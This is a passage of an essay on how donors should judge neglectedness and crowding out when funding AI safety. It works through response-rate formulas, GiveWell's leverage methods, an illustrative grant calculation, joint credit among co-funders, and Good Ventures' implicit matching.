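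An r between 0 and −0.1 could still reflect a strong reaction from donors, because replacing even a tenth of the $30.5 billion would require them to raise their giving to science by about an eighth. Here r is close to zero mainly because donors have much less money than the government. But MacArthur's $17 million a year was tiny compared with the roughly $100 billion that American foundations give in total. They could easily have replaced it, so their failure to do so is better evidence about what they wanted to fund.

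The same imbalance applies to AI safety. A government could easily replace a foundation's grants if it wanted to, but foundations would struggle to replace a large government programme.

The federal cuts also make AI safety spending harder to interpret. Suppose a professor loses a federal grant for research on reliable machine learning, and a safety foundation then pays for the same work. The foundation displaced no public money, because the federal grant had already ended, and the research would have stopped without the foundation's money. But a chart would show philanthropy rising as public money fell, which looks like crowding out.

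## Is neglectedness fixed, or does spending change it?

Donors who compare problems rarely know how other funders will react to them. They can usually find out roughly how much money a problem already gets, and many use that as a guide to where an extra dollar would do most good. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* compares problems by scale, solvability and neglectedness, and also considers how well a person suits the work. The formal version multiplies three ratios:

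- Scale: the good done for each 1% of the problem solved.
- Solvability: the percentage of the problem solved for each 1% increase in resources.
- Neglectedness: the percentage increase in resources for each extra dollar.

A million dollars increases funding by 2% in a field that gets $50 million and by 1% in a field that gets $100 million. If the fields have the same scale and solvability, the money does twice as much good in the one with less funding.

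This calculation works best when returns are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of spending does the same amount of good. Going from $50 million to $100 million then achieves as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who proposed measuring neglectedness as one divided by the work already done, points to a similar pattern in manufacturing, where each doubling of production tends to cut costs by a fixed percentage. Logarithmic returns would predict this if knowledge builds up in certain ways.

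### The value of a dollar when others respond

Suppose the good a field does is proportional to the logarithm of its total spending, T. An extra dollar is then worth 1 ÷ T if nobody else reacts. If others do react, total spending changes by 1 + r dollars, so the first dollar is worth:

(1 + r) ÷ T

Suppose two fields are equal in scale and solvability. Field A has $100 million and an r of +0.5, so a dollar given to it adds $1.50 to the field. Field B has $50 million and an r of −0.5, so a dollar given to it adds only 50 cents. A is the better choice even though it is more crowded, but a donor who looks only at budgets would choose B.

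| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending (T) | 100 | 50 |
| Response rate (r) | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Value of a dollar, ignoring r | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Value with r | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| Value with r, if outside money is worth 0.006 elsewhere | 0.012 | 0.013 |

The last row corrects a mistake in the row above it, which treats outside money as if it had no other use. If outside money would do c worth of good per dollar elsewhere, the value of the donor's dollar is:

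(1 + r) ÷ T − r × c

When c is 0.006, the 50 cents that A attracts would have done 0.003 worth of good elsewhere, so A's value falls to 0.012. The 50 cents that outsiders withdraw from B does 0.003 worth of good elsewhere, so B's value rises to 0.013. B is again the better choice, as it is whenever c is above 0.005. If outside money would do as much good elsewhere as in the field, r makes no difference.

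The value of c can also be negative, for example if an AI company spends the money it saves on making its models more capable. Displacing a company's safety budget is then worse than displacing a ministry's, even if r is the same.

Differences in r could change a donor's choice between two fields, but probably only if their budgets are not too far apart. Some of the most extreme estimates from charities and science were −0.76 for US charities and +0.64 for defence research. Taken at face value, they make 1 + r about seven times larger for defence research than for US charities, which could easily reverse the ranking of two fields whose budgets differ by a factor of two or three. But philanthropy for climate risk was about 20 times philanthropy for AI safety. If r is −0.5 in AI safety, it would have to be above +9 in climate for climate to rank higher, assuming equal scale and solvability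 and counting only philanthropy.

The exception is when r is close to −1, because then a dollar adds almost nothing however small the field. Budolfson and Spears (2019), in *The hidden zero problem*, describe the same danger for a single charity. They multiply together the good done per unit of the charity's activity, the activity that each dollar of its budget buys, and how much a donation changes the budget. If a large funder always tops the budget up to the same level, the last factor is zero, so a small donor's gift adds nothing to the charity's work, even if the charity is excellent.

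### Is a crowded field always a worse bet?

Some critics doubt that an extra dollar does less good where others have already spent more. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on 80,000 Hours' framework, gives the example of problems where work does no good until it is finished, such as developing a vaccine. Researchers may do the easy parts first, but the vaccine needs the hard parts too, so the last dollar is worth as much as the first. The essay counts AI alignment among these problems if a nearly aligned system would still be disastrous.

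The essay also argues that returns diminish more slowly in larger problems. A hundred million dollars might pay for most of the easy work on one parasitic disease but hardly begin to improve global governance. The essay therefore objects to 80,000 Hours listing the US government's climate spending, roughly $8 billion a year, as an argument against working on climate change. The formula also fails for a problem that nobody works on, because any spending is an infinite percentage increase. In practice, the first dollar often does very little, since a new field has no experts to hire and no organisations to fund.

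In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Broi considers changes that need a minimum effort, such as passing a law. Suppose two donors each have one unit of money. A safe project produces 0.6 units of value if one donor funds it and 1 if both do. A campaign produces nothing if one donor funds it and 2 if both do. Donors who always choose the best opportunity for their next dollar will both fund the safe project and produce 1, although they could produce 2 if they agreed to fund the campaign.

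Broi accepts that this does not show that returns usually increase, since donors rarely know how much a campaign needs. Suppose success could require any amount up to $100 million, with every amount equally likely. At the start, each million adds one percentage point to the chance of success. If the campaign has spent $50 million without success, the next million has a 2% chance of being enough, so the campaign is more promising even though it is less neglected. But its failure so far might mean that it needs far more than $100 million or will never work.

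Political movements can also benefit from having more supporters. One large protest is harder to ignore than ten small ones, and a legislator risks less by supporting a bill that forty colleagues already back. In those cases, early support raises both r and the value of later support. A donor's money might still do more for a cause with almost no supporters.

#### Money and people

A field can have plenty of money and still be short of people. Replying to *Against neglectedness*, someone from 80,000 Hours suggested calculating a field's effective resources by multiplying the square root of its funding by the square root of its talent. With 100 units of each, the field has 100 effective units, and one more unit of talent adds about half an effective unit. If funding rises to 400 while talent stays at 100, one more unit of talent adds about one effective unit.

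The extra person now adds twice as many effective units but does the same amount of good as before, because the field has 200 units and, with logarithmic returns, each one is worth half as much. Under these assumptions, new funding doesn't reduce the value of a researcher's work. Philanthropic spending on AI safety has grown much faster than staff, so a donor with a million dollars and a researcher choosing a career should use different figures for how neglected the field is.

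#### What should donors measure?

Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, argues that people use "neglectedness" to mean different things. It can mean that more money would pay for more promising projects, that the donor cares about a problem much more than society does, or that few people and little money go to the problem now. Only the first is close to what a donor wants to know. The other two are easier to measure, but Oesterheld says it is difficult to infer the value of an extra dollar from them, because returns can diminish at different speeds and in different ways.

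The reason a field has little money also matters. If other funders share a donor's goals and know as much, they will already have moved money to wherever it does the most good. A small budget may then mean that they looked at the field and found little worth funding. If they have different goals, a small budget is better evidence of good opportunities, and the donor has less outside money to displace. If they haven't heard of the problem, the opportunities may be just as good now, but other funders may soon start funding it too. AI safety's early donors probably benefited both from other funders' different goals and from their ignorance of the problem, though by late 2026 ignorance explains much less of the field's neglect.

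MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) suggest a different measure, leverage, in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*. Leverage is the progress from the next dollar divided by the average progress per dollar over the whole problem. Suppose solving a problem would take $10 billion, so that $100 million solves 1% of it on average. If the next $100 million would solve 3%, leverage is 3. If every dollar achieves the same amount, leverage stays at 1 however much others have spent.

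This measure better describes what donors hope to find in a neglected field, and MacAskill and colleagues note that leverage can be high even when a lot of work is under way. But grantmakers already use "leverage" to mean a positive r. A field can have plenty of easy work left and attract no outside money, or attract a great deal of it after the easy work is finished. Donors need to know both how much easy work is left and how other funders will react, and MacAskill and colleagues' measure doesn't include other funders' reactions.

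Defenders of the original importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework reply that its formal version never assumed diminishing returns. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, a draft from October 2025, points out that the percentages in the formula cancel, which leaves the good done per extra dollar whatever the shape of returns. That is true, but a donor then has to estimate solvability separately for every level of spending, and the draft admits that people rarely know the exact curve.

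The more practical defence is that neglectedness is a first filter. Total spending is hard to measure, but r is much harder to estimate, and nobody can do it for every problem a donor might consider. When one field gets 20 or 100 times as much as another, the budgets are probably enough to decide which to look into first. They help little in choosing between two AI safety grants, where the main question is often whether another funder would pay.

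Even as a filter, neglectedness depends on what a donor counts. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a guide to rough calculations of this kind, warns against using a broad version of a problem to estimate its importance and a narrow one to estimate spending on it. Someone who counted every catastrophic risk from AI but only the $550 million that philanthropists gave in 2025 would make this mistake. Adding the rough estimates of spending by companies, governments and universities would make the field look only a third to a half as neglected.

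### Money that arrives later

Neglectedness also changes over time. If philanthropists commit the expected $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026 and others spend what they did in 2025, the field's total will roughly double in a year. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar would then be worth about half as much. Much of that change comes from the early funders. Coefficient Giving said it expected its giving to grow significantly in 2026, partly because the assets available to Good Ventures had risen by about 50% since the end of 2023.

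A donor who expects more funding later should judge lasting research by the total that will eventually be spent, not by current spending. Suppose funders have spent $100 million on a research question and will spend another $400 million before anyone needs the answer. A dollar of similar research now adds to an eventual total of $500 million. If a dollar's value is inversely proportional to total spending, this one is worth a fifth of what today's total implies. This is true even if the dollar has no effect on what others spend.

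But the answer may be needed sooner. If there is a 25% chance that dangerous systems arrive before the extra $400 million, the dollar is worth 1 ÷ 100 in that case and 1 ÷ 500 otherwise, or 0.004 on average. More than 60% of that value comes from the case where dangerous systems arrive first, although it is less likely. A donor who thinks AI could become dangerous soon should therefore give less weight to the money expected in 2028.

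The same $400 million raises the value of work that affects how people spend it. If spending $1 million to train grantmakers made all of the later money 1% more productive, it would be as good as adding $4 million later. If only $100 million were coming, the same training would be worth $1 million. Standards, public data and experienced managers can have a similar effect. Some opportunities also disappear over time, and a comment on *Urgency in the ITN framework* argues that acting early may be far easier than challenging an established industry five or ten years later.

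Expected money doesn't always come, as Longview Philanthropy found in nuclear security when FTX collapsed. If the later $400 million has only a 50% chance of arriving, and nothing arrives otherwise, the training is worth $2 million instead of $4 million. The training is still a good investment, but a donor who cut research because they assumed the money was certain would have made a mistake.

### Working out the value of one grant

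A grantmaker can avoid estimating r for a whole field by asking who else would pay for a particular project. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, has done this for years. Its *Revisiting leverage* (2018) explains the method with an imaginary charity that buys $5,000 of pills and so causes a government to spend $5,000 handing them out. Together they save 1,000 lives. Without the charity, the government would have saved 250 lives with its $5,000.

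Counting everyone's costs equally gives $10 for each life saved. GiveWell used to do this, then for several years discounted costs that fell on others. It now counts only the charity's $5,000 and subtracts the 250 lives, which gives about $6.67 a life. A charity that claimed all 1,000 lives for its $5,000 would get $5 a life, but that treats the government's money as free. GiveWell's current method is the same as subtracting r × c in the formula above, with r = +1.

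For the charities GiveWell recommended in 2017, the adjustment made less difference than one might expect. Compared with counting all costs equally, it doubled the estimated value of one deworming charity, because governments and drug companies paid about 60% of its programmes' costs. It cut the estimated value of the Against Malaria Foundation by 20%, because other funders would have paid for some of its bednets.

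GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) describes a more recent example, a programme that gives children medicine to prevent malaria. GiveWell thought that without its money, there was a 20% chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would pay for it in Sokoto, a Nigerian state, and a 65% chance in Togo. It estimated that money displaced from the Global Fund, one of those two funders, would do about 14% as much good elsewhere.

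If we apply the 14% to both funders, a dollar keeps about 83% of its apparent value in Sokoto and about 44% in Togo. In Sokoto, GiveWell put the programme's overall value at about 30 times that of giving people cash, compared with 11 times in Togo. If Togo had Sokoto's 20% chance of another funder, its figure would be about 21. Displacement therefore accounts for a large part of the difference between the two places.

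The same method works for an AI safety grant. Suppose a foundation is considering giving $5 million to a non-profit that would test AI models for dangerous capabilities, and that each dollar spent on the tests does one unit of good. All numbers below are illustrative.

| Who pays if the foundation doesn't | Chance | Good done per dollar freed | Value of the grant in this case | Value × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
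| Nobody | 40% | – | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Another safety foundation | 40% | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| A government institute | 10% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| An AI company | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The grant is worth 3.5 units, or 70% of what it appears to be worth. Without the grant, the chance that the other foundation would pay is the same as the chance that nobody would. But displacing the foundation's money loses little value, because it would spend the $5 million on other safety work that is nearly as good. If it would instead spend the money outside AI safety, at 0.2 units per dollar, the grant's value would fall to 2.5 units. A commenter on GiveWell's post made a similar point about malaria funders, whose next best project may not be much worse than the one they give up.

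Now suppose that if the tests go ahead, there is a 20% chance that their results persuade the government to move $4 million into testing. Each million dollars does 0.8 units of good there instead of 0.2, so the move adds 2.4 units. The grant gets credit for this only in the 40% of cases where the tests would not have happened without it, because in the other 60% the government would have seen the same results anyway. The grant therefore adds 40% of 20% of 2.4, or about 0.2 units, which brings the total to 3.7.

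The grant is therefore worth about 74 cents on the dollar. A project 80% as good would be a better choice if nobody else would ever fund it. For this project alone, r is −0.6, ignoring what the government adds. For AI safety as a whole, r is only about −0.14, because the other foundation's money stays in the field and the government sometimes adds more.

These results are only as reliable as the probabilities behind them. When a reader asked where the 20% and 65% came from, GiveWell replied that such numbers were "necessarily subjective guesses". It publishes ranges to show the uncertainty, and it has occasionally checked whether programmes it turned down found money elsewhere. An AI safety foundation could check its own rejected applications this way. However, other funders may have rejected some of them for the same good reasons, which would make displacement look rarer than it is. The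 foundation can also ask other funders about their plans. GiveWell's Alex Bowles described uncertainty about others' plans as a key challenge in a year when GiveWell risked missing urgent gaps or filling ones that someone else would have filled.

The method is weakest on long-term effects. GiveWell said in 2018 that its model left out the chance that governments would eventually take over a new programme, and that it considered this separately. In 2017, for example, it gave one new programme more money than the calculation justified, partly for this reason. In AI safety, later government funding may be the largest effect. Suppose the tests in the example also had a 5% chance of leading to a $50 million government programme, again with each dollar doing 0.8 units of good instead of 0.2. If the grantmaker gets credit only in the 40% of cases where nobody else would have paid, that adds another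 0.6 units, three times as much as the government's $4 million. A 1% chance would add only 0.12, and it is hard to see how a grantmaker could tell 1% from 5%.

### Who can claim credit for a joint project?

Many AI safety projects have several funders, and each may be right that the project would not have happened without its money. Suppose a training centre needs $10 million and does 30 units of good. One funder pays $4 million and two others pay $3 million each. If no one else would have replaced any funder who withdrew, each can claim all 30 units, for a total of 90.

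If the three funders acted on those claims, they could all make a bad investment. Suppose each could do four units of good per million dollars elsewhere. Their combined $10 million would then do 40 units of good elsewhere, compared with 30 at the centre, so they shouldn't open it. But the largest funder would compare the centre's 30 units with the 16 its own money could do elsewhere, and decide to join. The other two would each compare 30 with 12 and make the same mistake.

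The solution is to subtract the good that the other funders' money would do elsewhere, as the formula does. If the largest funder withdrew, the other two would do 24 units of good elsewhere with their $6 million. The largest funder's participation therefore adds only six units, while its own money could do 16 elsewhere, so it should decline to join.

If the funders' money would do only two units of good per million elsewhere, the centre is a good idea. By the same calculation, the largest funder adds 18 units and each of the others adds 16, so all three are right to join. These figures still add up to 50, although the centre does only 30 units of good. Each funder can correctly use its own figure to decide whether to join, but adding the figures together counts the same benefits more than once. Funders who want the figures in their annual reports to add up could divide the 30 units in proportion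 to what they paid, which gives 12, 9 and 9.

The three funders' claims can also add up to less than the whole. If a fourth funder was ready to replace any one of them, each only freed the fourth funder's money for something else. Their contributions would then be eight, six and six units, or 20 in total.

GiveWell's *Leverage in charity* (2011) gives an extreme example of the problem of joint claims, in which a hypothetical charity asks 50 million people for $1 each, on condition that everyone else gives, and tells each person that their dollar brings in the other $49,999,999. It also describes two real charities that presented their costs in opposite ways. One had donated drugs and asked donors to pay for delivery, while the other bought bednets and left partners to pay for delivery. Each could tell whoever paid for the missing part that the rest was free.

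When two funders each give on condition that the other does, it is hard to tell which is influencing the other. GiveWell suspects that very high leverage is often a bad sign. If a dollar appears to bring in $9, the other funder is paying 90% of the cost and might well have paid the last 10% too. If a dollar brings in ten cents, the other funder is less likely to have been willing to pay for the whole project. By this reasoning, the size of the NSF's $15 million contribution to its safety programme is a reason to doubt that Open Philanthropy's $5 million brought it in, although their long negotiations are a reason to doubt this less.

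### How a limit on one donor's share creates a match

Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees limit the share of their budget that any one donor can provide, which creates a similar arrangement, although it usually isn't a formal offer. If a group limits Good Ventures to half of its budget, Good Ventures can give up to one dollar for each dollar from others. With a limit of 40%, it can give up to 67 cents, and with a limit of a third, 50 cents.

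A new donor's money can raise or lower Good Ventures' giving to a group, depending on how much others have already given. Suppose a group could use $10 million and Good Ventures would pay for all of it, but the group takes no more than half its funding from Good Ventures. If other donors give $3 million, Good Ventures also gives $3 million. Another $1 million from a new donor lets Good Ventures give $1 million more, so r for the group is +1. Once other donors have given $5 million and Good Ventures has matched it, the group has all the money it can use. The next outside million then replaces a million from Good Ventures, and r is −1.

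The match also lets both donors claim credit for the same money. A new donor can say that its dollar brought in one from Good Ventures, and Good Ventures can say that its offer attracted the new donor. Coefficient Giving has sometimes made the offer explicit, with formal one-for-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors. In those cases Good Ventures has a stronger case that it influenced the donor, but the group still receives only $2.

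Coefficient Giving says it can typically recommend grants to outside donors that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal AI safety grants. The implicit match is one of its reasons, so a donor shouldn't double the estimate to account for the match. Its other reasons are that Good Ventures chooses not to fund some good projects, and that in policy work the source of money affects what a group can achieve. A conservative group benefits from recognisably conservative donors, and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones. Good Ventures can't provide that benefit itself, which makes displacement less likely. Coefficient Giving was trying to recruit donors when it gave this estimate, but its reasons are plausible whatever the exact multiple.

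A group that depends heavily on Good Ventures may therefore be an unusually good place for someone else to give, even though it already has a large funder. That could change once Anthropic's employees can give away their shares. If they give to the same groups, some will soon have all the outside money they need, and later donations will mostly save Good Ventures money.
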